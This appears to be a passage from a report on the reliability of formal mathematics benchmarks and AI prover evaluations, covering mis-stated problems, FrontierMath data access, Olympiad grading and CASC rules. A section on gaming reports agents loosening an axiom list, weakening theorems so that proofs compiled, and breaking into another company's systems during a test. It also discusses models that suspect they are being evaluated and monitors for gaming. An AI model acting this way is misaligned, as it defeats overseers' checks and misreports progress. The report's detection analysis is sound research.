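Even specialists who write statements by hand need a second check. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months translating the main results of 50 recent Annals papers. They reviewed every statement in depth and then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audit them. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. The team corrected these before release, and nobody has found another since. The error rate is striking because the results were mostly the easiest to state, and Mathlib already contained all the necessary definitions for 36 of the 50.

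In seven other cases, the audit found that the published theorem lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. For example, one theorem's upper bound includes the logarithm of a certain size. If the size is one, the logarithm and the bound are both zero, but the bounded quantity is positive. Specialists would understand that the theorem excludes this case, but a Lean statement has to exclude it explicitly.

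By 2 October 2026, AI systems had produced accepted proofs of 40 of the 50 statements. These proofs are good evidence that the 40 statements are not false, but they do not rule out contradictory assumptions or conclusions that are too weak, since both make a statement easier to prove.

Many problems in *Formal Conjectures* have no known proof that could expose a bad translation. The benchmark's maintainers therefore add simple test statements about each new definition, because a wrong definition often makes an easy consequence false. Such tests and basic facts make up 36% of the collection. The maintainers also run AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, to look for proofs and disproofs, and they report that the results mainly reveal faulty statements. *Formal Conjectures* reports 291 corrected errors, while Browning and colleagues counted 511 by October 2026. The counts may differ because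 of their dates or because of what each team considered a separate error.

### Erdős Problem 124

In November 2025 Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, Harmonic's AI prover, to prove a statement from *Formal Conjectures* that corresponded to an open problem by Paul Erdős. The proof was correct, but it was surprisingly short because the statement was much easier than Erdős's original problem.

Erdős Problem 124 concerns numbers whose digits in a given base are all 0 or 1. In base 3 these are 0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on, in base 4 they are 0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on, and in base 7 they are 0, 1, 7, 8, 49 and so on. For these three bases, the question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of one such number from each base. Erdős asked this for any set of different bases d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6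 = 1.

Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* lists two versions. In the easier one, which Erdős published in 1997, all the numbers above are permitted. In the harder one, which he published with three colleagues in 1996, the last k digits must be zero, for some fixed k of at least one, and the bases must have no common factor. With k = 1, the permitted numbers in base 3 are only 0, 3, 9, 12 and so on. The number 6 is 1 + 5 + 0 in the easier version but has no such sum in the harder one. Every number permitted in the harder version is also permitted in the easier one, so a proof of the harder version would settle the easier one for the same bases. Aristotle's proof is of the easier version and does not settle the harder one.

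Sources differ on what went wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the case as a faulty formalization that nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, disagreed in his reply to Nguyễn (2025) in the Lean forum discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, writing that the formal statement matched a problem Erdős had asked in at least one source. He speculated that Erdős might have had the harder version in mind in 1997 and written it down wrongly. *Formal Conjectures* adds that the first Lean statement contained an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof did not use it.

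Bloom's account fits the two published versions better. The translation was close enough to the 1997 text, but that text may not have expressed what Erdős meant. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously and that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version. A reviewer who compared the Lean statement only with the 1997 text could have approved it and missed the harder problem.

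Bloom judged the solved version to be about as hard as a contest problem and doubted that anyone had thought about it seriously. The proof was therefore weak evidence that Aristotle could solve problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, even though the problem had been open for almost 30 years.

### What TPTP's methods would catch

TPTP's maintainers number every release and ask researchers to report which one they used. This prevents much of the confusion that surrounds miniF2F. Each file describes its problem in English, gives the source and lists later corrections. It also records the problem's expected status, for example that the conjecture follows from the axioms, that it does not, or that nobody knows whether it does.

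The expected status makes some errors visible. Suppose a contributor forgets to require that certain points be different and records the conjecture as a theorem. A program that searches for counterexamples may find one in which all the points coincide, and the maintainers can see from the conflict with the recorded status that the problem needs checking. A proof that never uses the conjecture can also expose contradictory axioms. Many different systems have run on the library for decades, so both kinds of error have had many chances to surface.

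CASC's difficulty rating also protects against false statements. In the theorem divisions, it normally excludes problems that no prover has solved, so an unprovable statement can enter only if an unsound prover has wrongly been credited with solving it. Most Lean benchmarks have no such filter, and adding one would also remove the hardest true statements.

None of this would catch a true statement that is weaker than intended. For example, 2⁶ + 6² = 100 is a theorem, so sound provers would not give conflicting results on it and no counterexample would appear. The same applies to the ProofNet exercise that covers only complex numbers and to the easier version of Problem 124. TPTP's tag for biased problems would not help either, because a weakened statement need not favour any prover. A false statement can also go undetected for years if no program can refute it.

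Weakened statements matter less in CASC because its results are about formal problems. If a contributor to TPTP accidentally states an easier theorem, CASC can still fairly compare how well provers handle it. People usually take a miniF2F score to show how well a system solves math contest problems, so the same mistake makes the score misleading.

Benchmark authors could adopt TPTP's release numbers and status records, but they would still need people or models to compare each statement with its source. In the discussion of Problem 124, the mathematician Joseph Myers suggested that evaluators run an AI system on everything in *Formal Conjectures* as of a given date and report its successes, its failures and the statements it showed to be faulty. They would repeat the test as systems improve and the collection grows.

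## Reported cases of gaming and what detects it

Badly translated problems and software faults usually change scores by accident, but a score can also rise because a developer, or the system under test, exploits a weakness in the evaluation. A developer who secretly stores the proofs of ten likely contest problems is gaming the contest. An AI agent that alters the file recording its results is itself gaming the test, perhaps without its developer's knowledge. A developer who chooses search settings by their results on the public problem library, and explains this in the entry, is not gaming the contest, although the result may be the overtuning that CASC's entrants and organisers have long argued about.

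Any of these could add ten points, so you can't tell from the score alone which has happened. New problems would expose the stored proofs and the overtuned settings, but an agent that can alter its results can do so on any problem.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Outsiders can rarely prove that a company has gamed a test, but they can sometimes show that it had the opportunity. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the benchmark's 300 core problems. Epoch may test any company's models on them, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI also received the solutions to all but 50 held-out problems.

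Epoch's contract required it to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, but received it only in time for the announcement of OpenAI's o3 model. Even then, Epoch did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying for the problems, but many didn't know. Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open and promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they take part.

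OpenAI also agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally, according to the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. One participant wanted a written agreement, arguing that the company would then face greater legal risk if a whistleblower revealed that it had broken the agreement.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, for the original version of the benchmark, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the first three tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. In the fourth and hardest tier, Epoch withheld 20 of the 48 problems entirely. Withholding only the solutions gives weaker protection, because a company could pay mathematicians to solve the 53 lower-tier problems whose solutions it lacked, or let its models practise on them.

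The table shows how GPT-5.4 Pro did on each part.

| Tiers | Problems whose solutions OpenAI had | Problems whose solutions Epoch withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Epoch reports that neither difference is statistically significant. In the lower tiers, the gap is in the direction that leaked solutions would produce, but its margin of error is about 15 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 25 points in that direction to 5 in the other. In tier 4, the model did better on the withheld problems, as GPT-5.2 Pro had done before it. Those problems may be easier, in which case the comparison could hide some benefit from having the solutions.

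Models from other companies would be a useful control, because their developers never had access. If Anthropic's and Google's models also did 30 points better on the withheld problems of tier 4, the difference would probably be due to difficulty. If they did equally well on both parts, the difference in OpenAI's results would need another explanation.

OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the version released on 12 June 2026, for which Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists a FrontierMath data audit among its 2026 work for OpenAI, along with a verifier for a newer collection of unsolved problems. That collection has different terms. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on the open problems, any developer can pay to use the programs that check solutions, and Epoch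 promises to treat all developers alike and give none of them exclusive access.

### Who graded the Olympiad proofs

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported that their models had scored 35 of the 42 points. OpenAI told AFP (2025) that three former IMO medallists had independently marked each of its proofs, while Google DeepMind submitted its proofs to the Olympiad's own coordinators. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced Google DeepMind's result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as calling this the first official gold-level grading of an AI system.

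Reuters reported that OpenAI announced its score on the Saturday of the closing ceremony and said it had permission from an IMO board member. The IMO had asked the companies whose results it certified to wait, and allowed them to publish on the following Monday.

Former medallists are well qualified to mark such proofs, and nothing suggests that they were too generous. But a company that arranges its own grading could replace a strict marker or decide not to publish a disappointing result. The IMO's coordinators had no stake in the result, and they had just graded the work of 641 students on the same problems.

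Official grading assesses only the submitted proof. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* quotes Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, as saying that the organisation could not verify how much computing power the companies had used, whether people had helped, or whether the results could be reproduced. A company could have generated a thousand proofs of each problem and submitted the best, and the coordinators would have seen only that one.

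Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), reported perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved one. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that Xiaohongshu's model, dots-note-3.0, is the lightest of a family of three. The only account of the test conditions comes from Xiaohongshu itself, in AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. It said that companies received the problems only after the students had finished, had to submit within a time limit and could not let people intervene, and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions.

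The same AFP report mentions a test by Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures. He gave the problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot, and said that all four had scored 42. His grading carries less authority than the IMO's, but anyone who can use the same systems can repeat his test. However, solutions soon appear online, and a model with web access might find them.

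The First Proof tests combine outside grading with control over how the systems are run. First Proof (2026) reports that in the October round no system had any human input, and that the organisers published the source code, system logs and costs along with the proofs. The IMO has no comparable record of how companies produced their proofs.

### Attempts and unreported failures

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem at each attempt. If it makes ten independent attempts and a checker picks out any success, its chance of solving the problem is

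1 − (1 − 0.10)¹⁰ = 0.65

or 65%. Lean's kernel can act as this checker. With a numerical answer, the model usually has to decide which of its ten attempts to submit, and if it chooses at random its chance is still 10%. An evaluator who gives credit when any of the ten answers is right is effectively letting the answer key do the choosing.

The rise to 65% also depends on every problem being equally hard for the model. A model that always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the rest also scores 10% on a single attempt, but its score stays at 10% however often it tries. Real models fall somewhere between. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the original 48 problems. The model solved six problems in each run and eight different problems across both. If every problem had the same chance of being solved, independently in each run, the two runs together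 should have solved about eleven.

Extra attempts can make a weaker system look equal to a stronger one when readers see only the percentage solved. GPT-5.4 solved 38% of the tier 4 problems at least once in ten runs, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved the same share in a single run. Further attempts eventually help less. According to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems across 32 runs, but only one that no other system had solved. ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 49% across 16 runs, including 14 problems that no other system had solved.

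More attempts also make a faulty checker more harmful. If a checker accepts one bad proof in 100, a model that cannot solve a problem will get credit for it 10% of the time with ten attempts and 63% of the time with 100.

A company can also repeat the whole test and publish its best run. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 48 problems, its average score is 50%, but the best of ten runs will average about 61%. The gain is smaller when the model always solves some problems and never solves others. An evaluator can prevent all this by fixing the number of attempts beforehand and reporting every run.

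Spending more on each problem has a similar effect. ProofCouncil, which is built on GPT-6 Astra, finished two problems ahead of Astra in First Proof's October round. Its run cost $1,888, while Astra's cost $36. The two extra problems are a real achievement, but they are better evidence of what someone can get from Astra with 52 times the money than of a better underlying model.

Failures can also go unreported when developers choose which problems to report. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined OpenAI's October release of 372 results. OpenAI describes 63% of them, or about 234, as complete solutions, and most of the others as solutions to special cases. The complete solutions amount to about 6% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI posed, though it may have left out some successes when it selected among the outputs.

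Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator", because the number of problems attempted is missing. They tested five AI systems on 68 open Erdős problems chosen in advance, with a budget of $300 per problem for each system. A system had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none. This is consistent with OpenAI's announcements, since Bloom chose the problems for their interest and difficulty, while a company that tries thousands of problems will find many that suit its model. The fixed test is a better guide to how a system will do on a hard problem that someone else has chosen.

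### Agents that change or study their tests

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which agents wrote 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days under human supervision. MIP\* = RE is a result about what a referee can verify by questioning two parties who share quantum entanglement but cannot communicate.

An agent loosened the project's list of permitted axioms, and an audit found the change fourteen minutes later. The looser list could have let through a proof that relied on an unproved assumption. A later audit confirmed that the library depends only on Lean's standard axioms, so the final theorem does not rely on any such assumption. The case suggests that projects can catch these changes when they check their own rules as well as their proofs, but it does not show how often such changes go unnoticed elsewhere.

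Agents on the same project also sometimes avoided a hard step by writing it into the theorem as an assumption or weakening the conclusion, and the result still compiled. On 29 April 2026, only the main theorem still had a placeholder instead of a proof, so the work looked nearly complete. But 114 of the 283 statements the project had to establish were unfinished in some other way. When the team restored the intended statements, the number of placeholders rose from one to as many as ten.

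The team then wrote programs to look for suspicious assumptions. When it later ran the final version of one program on old copies of the library, the program flagged 63 statements in the copy from 6 May and none in copies from 11 May onwards. The agents may have added these assumptions without meaning to deceive anyone. At first, the project treated a task as finished once its theorem compiled, and adding an assumption is often the easiest way to make a theorem compile.

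In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the agents seem to have been mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

### How CASC deters cheating

CASC's organisers rely on openness to discourage gaming by developers. Sutcliffe publishes the provers' source code, so rivals might find any stored solutions to TPTP problems. A prover's performance must also be reproducible. Other researchers can check this on the same computers as the contest, so differences in hardware don't affect the result.

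When entrants describe a prover's strategies, they must justify any tuning to the characteristics of specific problems and predict how well the prover will do in each division. If the prover did far better than predicted, rivals would have a reason to examine its code.

CASC's panel can disqualify an entrant for unfairness and change the rules if someone misuses them. The competition report must explain every disqualification. CASC also has a catch-all rule for unforeseen tricks, "No cheating is allowed," so an entrant can't defend a trick by pointing out that no rule mentions it. But the panel may have to decide after the contest what counts as cheating, which makes its independence important.

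These measures can be evaded because the organisers receive the program and the source code separately and trust that they match. A dishonest entrant could publish harmless source code and compete with a program that contains stored solutions. Entrants must supply everything needed to build the program, so a suspicious rival could build it and run it on the contest problems. If the rebuilt program solved far fewer problems than the one entered, the entrant would have to explain why. The organisers could remove most of the need for trust by building every program themselves, though that would add work before the contest. Even then, the source code of a prover with a neural network would not show which problems its developers had used for training.

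A language model that runs only on its developer's servers would not qualify for a ranking in CASC. Systems that cannot run on the competition's computers go into a demonstration division, where they receive no rank or trophy. Their entrants supervise the runs and decide whether to publish the source code. AI leaderboards often rank server-only models alongside models that anyone can download and rerun, but they could adopt CASC's distinction by listing the two groups separately.

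### Detecting gaming in a private model

When a company keeps a model's weights and training data private, outsiders have to rely on less direct evidence. The table compares five methods.

| Method | What it can catch | What it can miss | What can cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing old and new problems | Memorised answers and overtuning | Altered results, human help and extra attempts | Harder new problems |
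| Rerunning the test independently | Undisclosed attempts, special settings and human help | Answers learned in training | A different model version, time limit or harness |
| Reading logs | Human messages, copied solutions and changes to the test's files | Runs that the company doesn't share | Permitted use of published research |
| Auditing the harness | Invalid passes and files that an agent could change | Contamination and undisclosed runs | Unusual but valid solutions |
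| Reading the model's reasoning | Plans to exploit the scoring | Plans that the model doesn't write down | Harmless discussion of how the test works |

A comparison of old and new problems can easily miss an effect, as the FrontierMath figures show. If leaked solutions had raised GPT-5.4 Pro's score on the accessible problems of the lower tiers by ten points, a comparison of that size would find a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. A difference is even harder to detect when a model solves nearly every problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes tier 4 as saturated, and Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) gives the model's score as 97.6%, which is 40 of the 41 private problems in the current version. But access to some of the solutions cannot explain the whole score, because Astra must also have solved nearly all the problems that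 OpenAI couldn't see.

Independent reruns often give different scores, sometimes for innocent reasons. When OpenAI announced o3, it said the model could solve over 25% of FrontierMath with a lot of computing. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that Epoch measured about 10% after the release. The gap doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI inflated its claim, because its original results also included a lower figure. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* adds that the company had tested a prerelease version and that the set of problems had since changed.

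The harness, which is the software around the model, can by itself make a large difference to a score. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests game-like tasks rather than mathematics, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes another setup in which the model could write and run its own code. ARC Prize published both scores on the day of the launch, so readers could see how much the result depended on the harness. To detect gaming, a rerun has to use the same model version, harness and budget as the original. If any of these differ, the evaluator learns how robust the score is but not whether the developer was honest.

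Outsiders should also keep copies of the original announcements so they can detect later changes. Fortune compared snapshots of OpenAI's launch page for Astra and found that the company had briefly changed the FrontierMath scores of an older OpenAI model and of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The changes made Astra's lead look larger, but they do not show that anyone intended to mislead.

Logs can show how a model reached a suspiciously good answer. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one of FrontierMath's tier 4 problems, and it appears to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. FrontierMath allows models to search for papers, so this was not gaming, but it does affect what we can infer about the model's reasoning from its success. Such logs are useful only if the company shares them. Leech and colleagues report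 that OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the 372 results, and that it gave only a condensed account of what the model had tried for those ten.

Audits of the harness and its answers often find mistakes rather than gaming. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI found that several OpenAI models, including that one, had been denied credit because two problems were faulty. Audits can also catch invalid passes, such as those caused by the fault in Lean's warnings, and an audit revealed the loosened axiom list. Auditors should therefore check the permissions and settings as well as the proofs, though this won't show them what the model saw in training.

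Reading a model's reasoning can reveal why it did something, which the other methods rarely show. But most mentions of the scoring are harmless, since a model may discuss it for the same reasons a student would. Suppose ten of 10,000 runs involve gaming, and a monitoring program flags nine of those ten and 1% of the honest runs. Someone will then have to check about 109 flagged runs to find the nine that involve gaming. Companies may also show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning, which could leave out the sentence that reveals the gaming.

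A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If a model behaves well when it suspects a test, evaluators can't be sure it would do so when it thought nobody was checking.

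The institute's finding is relevant to whether an agent would tamper with a proof check if it could, although it does not concern mathematics. An agent that leaves the files alone during a test may not do so in ordinary work, which is one more reason to keep the statement, the axiom list and the scoring program out of its reach. Suspecting a test does not help a model prove a theorem, and a proof that passes a sound check is valid whether or not the model suspected a test while writing it.

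## Competition results compared with use in real mathematics and verification

A prover can win CASC with valid proofs of faithfully stated problems and still be the wrong tool for a particular user. CASC allows at least two minutes per problem and counts the problems solved. Someone writing a proof in Isabelle may want an answer within seconds, from a prover that can pick out a few useful facts among hundreds of irrelevant ones. CASC's organisers tried to include such conditions in the contest, and other researchers have tested the provers on Isabelle users' own goals.

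### CASC's divisions for applications

In 2000 CASC ran a division that contained only set-theory problems. Developers could have tuned a prover to set theory, which might suit someone who planned to work in the subject for years, but nobody did. The results therefore compared general-purpose provers on one subject and did not show what specialisation could achieve. CASC's 2013 rules no longer list the division.

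The large-theory division lasted longer. In 2013 its problems came from three proof assistants, HOL Light, Isabelle and Mizar. A prover received a whole batch of problems with a large shared core of axioms at once, rather than starting afresh on every problem as it does in the other divisions.

The 2016 rules of CASC show how a prover could benefit. Suppose a batch has 200 problems with a limit of 30 seconds each, the shortest the rules allowed. The prover then has a total of 6,000 seconds. It can spend 600 of them analysing the shared axioms before it starts, and a few more after each proof learning from it. This time isn't counted in the time recorded for any problem, but it does come out of the total. If this work doesn't save enough time on later proofs, the prover may run out of time before it reaches the last problems.

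The division later grew. TPTP's *Competition Divisions* lists 10,000 theorems for 2021, each in five versions, and a prover got credit for a theorem if it solved any one version. According to TPTP's *Divisions*, the 2022 contest had 8,000 theorems, each in six versions. Both contests also had a separate division of 720 theorems from Sledgehammer, and the organisers increased that number to 1,000 in 2023.

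By 2025 CASC no longer had a large-theory division, and few developers were entering the Sledgehammer division. CASC's *Systems, Division lists, and Entrants* (2025) names ten ranked systems in the first-order division but only two, E and Vampire, in the Sledgehammer division, where three others, including cvc5, ran unranked. Vampire won all eight divisions that year, but it had only one ranked rival in the Sledgehammer division. Sutcliffe ran neither of these divisions in 2026. TPTP still contains many problems from Isabelle and Mizar, so they can come up in the ordinary divisions, but a prover there cannot learn from one problem and use the result on the next.

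### How Sledgehammer uses a prover

When an Isabelle user calls Sledgehammer on a goal, the tool selects up to several hundred facts from the thousands available, mostly based on the symbols each fact shares with the goal. It translates these facts and the negation of the goal into a simpler logic and sends them to several provers. If a prover finds a contradiction, Sledgehammer passes the facts used in that proof to Metis, a slower prover inside Isabelle. Metis must find its own proof, which Isabelle's kernel checks.

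*Three Years of Experience with Sledgehammer, a Practical Link*, by Paulson and Blanchette, gives a small example, the theorem that removing the first element of a list never makes the list longer. Vampire proved it using five facts, and one call to Metis with those five proved it in Isabelle. Vampire's main contribution was to find the right five in a library of around 10,000. One prover's developer could hardly believe that anyone would use his system merely as a filter.

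This kind of use depends on abilities that a count of solved problems may not measure. Prover9 did poorly on the large inputs that Sledgehammer generates. Paulson and Blanchette saw great potential in the prover Gandalf but could not use it, because its output did not show clearly which axioms a proof had used. CASC's rule that every proof step must identify the formulas it was derived from therefore helps people who build tools on provers, as well as people who check proofs.

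### Three provers on Isabelle goals in 2010

The first large study of provers on users' goals appeared in 2010. In *Sledgehammer*, Böhme and Nipkow tested provers on 1,240 goals from seven Isabelle developments, on subjects including the fundamental theorem of algebra and a security protocol. People had written all seven without the Sledgehammer tool. Earlier evaluations had used hand-picked goals, leaving out very easy and very hard ones. Böhme and Nipkow kept every goal, including 72 that need proof by induction, which the provers could not do.

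They ran E, SPASS and Vampire with time limits from 5 to 120 seconds and gave Metis 30 seconds to rebuild each proof. They wanted to know how much work the provers could take over from people, so the rebuilt proofs mattered most. The table gives averages over all the goals.

| Prover | Found a proof in 5 s | Metis rebuilt it | Found a proof in 120 s | Metis rebuilt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 40% | 37% | 45% | 41% |
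| SPASS | 40% | 37% | 42% | 38% |
| Vampire | 35% | 33% | 49% | 44% |
| All three in parallel | 48% | 44% | 54% | 48% |

Vampire dominated CASC in those years, and Sutcliffe counted 14 consecutive wins in the first-order division by about 2015 in *Things you Can't do With a Vampire*. Vampire also came first on goals from Isabelle when given 120 seconds, but it came last when given five. It used a strategy schedule, so after five seconds it might not yet have reached the strategy that suited the goal. E and SPASS, the other two provers in the Isabelle comparison, did not use schedules. A CASC ranking, which is based on time limits of minutes, would therefore have led a user who wanted proofs within five seconds to choose the weakest of the three.

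Using several provers mattered more than which single prover was chosen. Running E, SPASS and Vampire together for five seconds solved as many goals as running Vampire alone for 120 seconds, with an eighth of the processor time. Doubling the limit to 240 seconds added at most ten goals per prover. Böhme and Nipkow also counted the goals that only one prover could solve, and found SPASS indispensable at short time limits and Vampire at long ones, while "nobody should be without E". Isabelle's developers made the combination of all three the default.

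Having to rebuild proofs could also change the provers' ranking. On the goals from the security protocol, with a 120-second limit, E found proofs for 58%, Vampire for 52% and SPASS for 41%. After Metis had tried to rebuild these proofs, E fell from first to last with 40%, behind Vampire with 46% and SPASS with 41%.

Across all the goals, about half of the failures to rebuild E's proofs came from Sledgehammer's translation rather than from a fault in E. To keep the problems short, Sledgehammer left out most type information, such as whether a symbol stands for a number or a list. A prover could then find a proof that was valid for the translated problem but mixed up types and so made no sense in Isabelle. For Vampire, this caused 5% of the failures, and its proofs were more often too hard for Metis. Sending full type information avoided most of these bad proofs but lowered the provers' success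 rates by around 10%, so Sledgehammer kept the shorter translation and relied on Isabelle to reject the bad proofs.

Even a rebuilt proof may save the user little work. When Paulson and Blanchette repeated the experiment with newer software and a fourth prover, Sledgehammer solved 52% of the goals. About a third of the goals were trivial, meaning that a standard Isabelle command could prove them without guidance. Sledgehammer solved 84% of the trivial goals but only 38% of the others. Out of 100 goals, that is about 28 trivial and 25 nontrivial ones, so more than half of its successes were on goals the user could have proved with a standard command.

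### Seventeen provers in 2022

Desharnais, Vukmirović and colleagues (2022) later repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Seventeen Provers Under the Hammer*. They chose 50 entries at random from the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection of Isabelle developments. They took 100 goals from each at regular intervals, because neighbouring goals tend to be alike, and gave each of 17 provers 30 seconds per goal. They did not rebuild the proofs in Isabelle, but guarded against wrong ones by using only sound translations and provers with a good record.

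The table compares four provers' results on the Isabelle goals with their results in CASC's 2025 first-order division. Each Isabelle result is for the input format in which that prover did best under the study's standard settings.

| Prover | Solved of 5,000 Isabelle goals, 2022 | Solved of 500 CASC problems, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| cvc5 | 2,779 (56%) | 290 (58%) |
| Vampire | 2,608 (52%) | 455 (91%) |
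| E | 2,557 (51%) | 364 (73%) |
| iProver | 2,418 (48%) | 367 (73%) |

cvc5 came first among the 17 provers on the Isabelle goals, but at CASC it solved far fewer problems than the other three. The versions are three years apart, so changes in the programs may explain part of the difference. Tuning may also have contributed, since cvc5's developers had supplied settings for short time limits, although Vampire's developers had also supplied a customised version.

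The kind of problem probably matters more. Half of cvc5's successful runs on Isabelle goals took no more than 0.3 seconds, and 90% took no more than 2.1 seconds. CASC excludes problems that most provers solve, so it gives little credit for speed and reliability on easy goals, which are common in Isabelle use. Results in CASC's higher-order division were a better guide to performance on Isabelle goals. Zipperposition, which won that division in 2020 and 2021, solved 2,718 of the Isabelle goals, the second-highest total.

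The ranking of the provers also depended on the number of facts in each problem, which Desharnais and colleagues varied from 16 to 1,024. cvc5 led with 256 and 512 facts, but Zipperposition led at the other five sizes they tried. Some provers performed badly with extra facts. Princess solved 1,734 goals with 64 facts per problem and only 172 with 1,024.

The translation made as much difference. On the same Isabelle goals, Leo-III solved 2,136 in one format and 447 in another. This helps explain why it ranked ninth on those goals but first in GRUNGE, an earlier comparison on 12,140 theorems from the proof assistant HOL4. Leo-III proved 7,090 of those theorems and Vampire proved 5,929, but Leo-III could read them in their original logic, while most of its rivals received inefficient translations. A team that picked a prover from the GRUNGE results and then used Sledgehammer's translations would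 have made a poor choice, even though both tests used real mathematics.

All the provers and settings together solved 3,508 goals, or 70.1%. An earlier study, which used a better method of selecting facts, solved 76.7% of the goals from 2010, but Desharnais and colleagues also suspect that those older goals were relatively easy. A sample of goals from seven developments can be unrepresentative, just as the Dagstuhl panellists warned that contest problems can be.

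The researchers also chose a combination of provers to run by starting with the best configuration and repeatedly adding the one that solved the most remaining goals. The best cvc5 configuration solved 2,859 goals, Zipperposition added 230 and Vampire another 77. Together, sixteen configurations solved 3,440.

Two of the four researchers disclosed that they had helped develop provers in the study. The team cautioned against reading the study as a competition, because they chose most of the settings themselves, whereas competition entrants control how their provers run. They thought developers should tune provers on Sledgehammer's problems as well as on TPTP, because some provers behaved badly on goals that looked unlike those used to tune them.

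### How well CASC's results served users

CASC results were still a good guide to which provers to shortlist, although they did not settle the order of the top provers. In the 2022 study, a user who picked Vampire, the long-standing first-order champion, would have solved 171 fewer goals than one who picked cvc5, or about 3% of the total. A user who picked one of the weakest entrants would have solved far fewer, since Zenon and agsyHOL each solved only about 800.

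Sledgehammer's history supports this. Its first three provers were all established CASC entrants, and by 2022 a large majority of Isabelle users had adopted the tool. Böhme and Nipkow credit CASC with setting standards for many years. They also observe that CASC had already shown that Metis could not compete with the leading provers, and their experiment gave the same result.

A count of solved problems does not measure everything users need. *My Life with an Automatic Theorem Prover* describes Blanchette's experience of maintaining Sledgehammer for several years, up to about 2014. In published tests on Sledgehammer problems, E, SPASS, Vampire and Z3 had very close results, although his newest results put Vampire clearly ahead. But Vampire's licence prevented him from distributing it with Isabelle, and the vast majority of users never installed it themselves, so they could call it only over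 the internet, through a TPTP service. Vampire's options were also poorly documented, and a bug fix could take months or even years to reach him.

CASC gave Blanchette access to Vampire's source code, a benefit that its rankings don't record. Vampire's website was so out of date that he usually worked from the code its developers had submitted to the contest. He also valued Vampire's detailed proofs, which Isabelle could normally replay step by step. Over five years, he or his tools found soundness bugs in seven external provers, including Vampire and Z3, but none in Isabelle. Because Isabelle rebuilds every proof, its users could use these provers without having to trust them. Vampire has since become easier to obtain, and Bártek and colleagues now supply ready-made programs for Unix-like systems.

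A contest winner can also do worse than an old program on a specialised task. *ATPs usage*, a document on the Lean community's forum, compares tools on research questions about equations. Mace4, a counterexample finder whose author stopped developing it in 2009, did better than Vampire's counterexample search. According to the document, the timings come from different computers and are not a proper benchmark, but they are still a good reason for a researcher to try both programs before choosing the one with more competition wins.

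### AI tests closer to real work

Most of the best-known scores for language-model provers come from contest problems, which are short, self-contained and known to have a neat solution. Someone formalising a new theory has to prove statements that rest on many earlier definitions, some of them recent. Such definitions can be a serious obstacle. In TaoBench, they lowered the scores of specialised provers by 26 percentage points on average.

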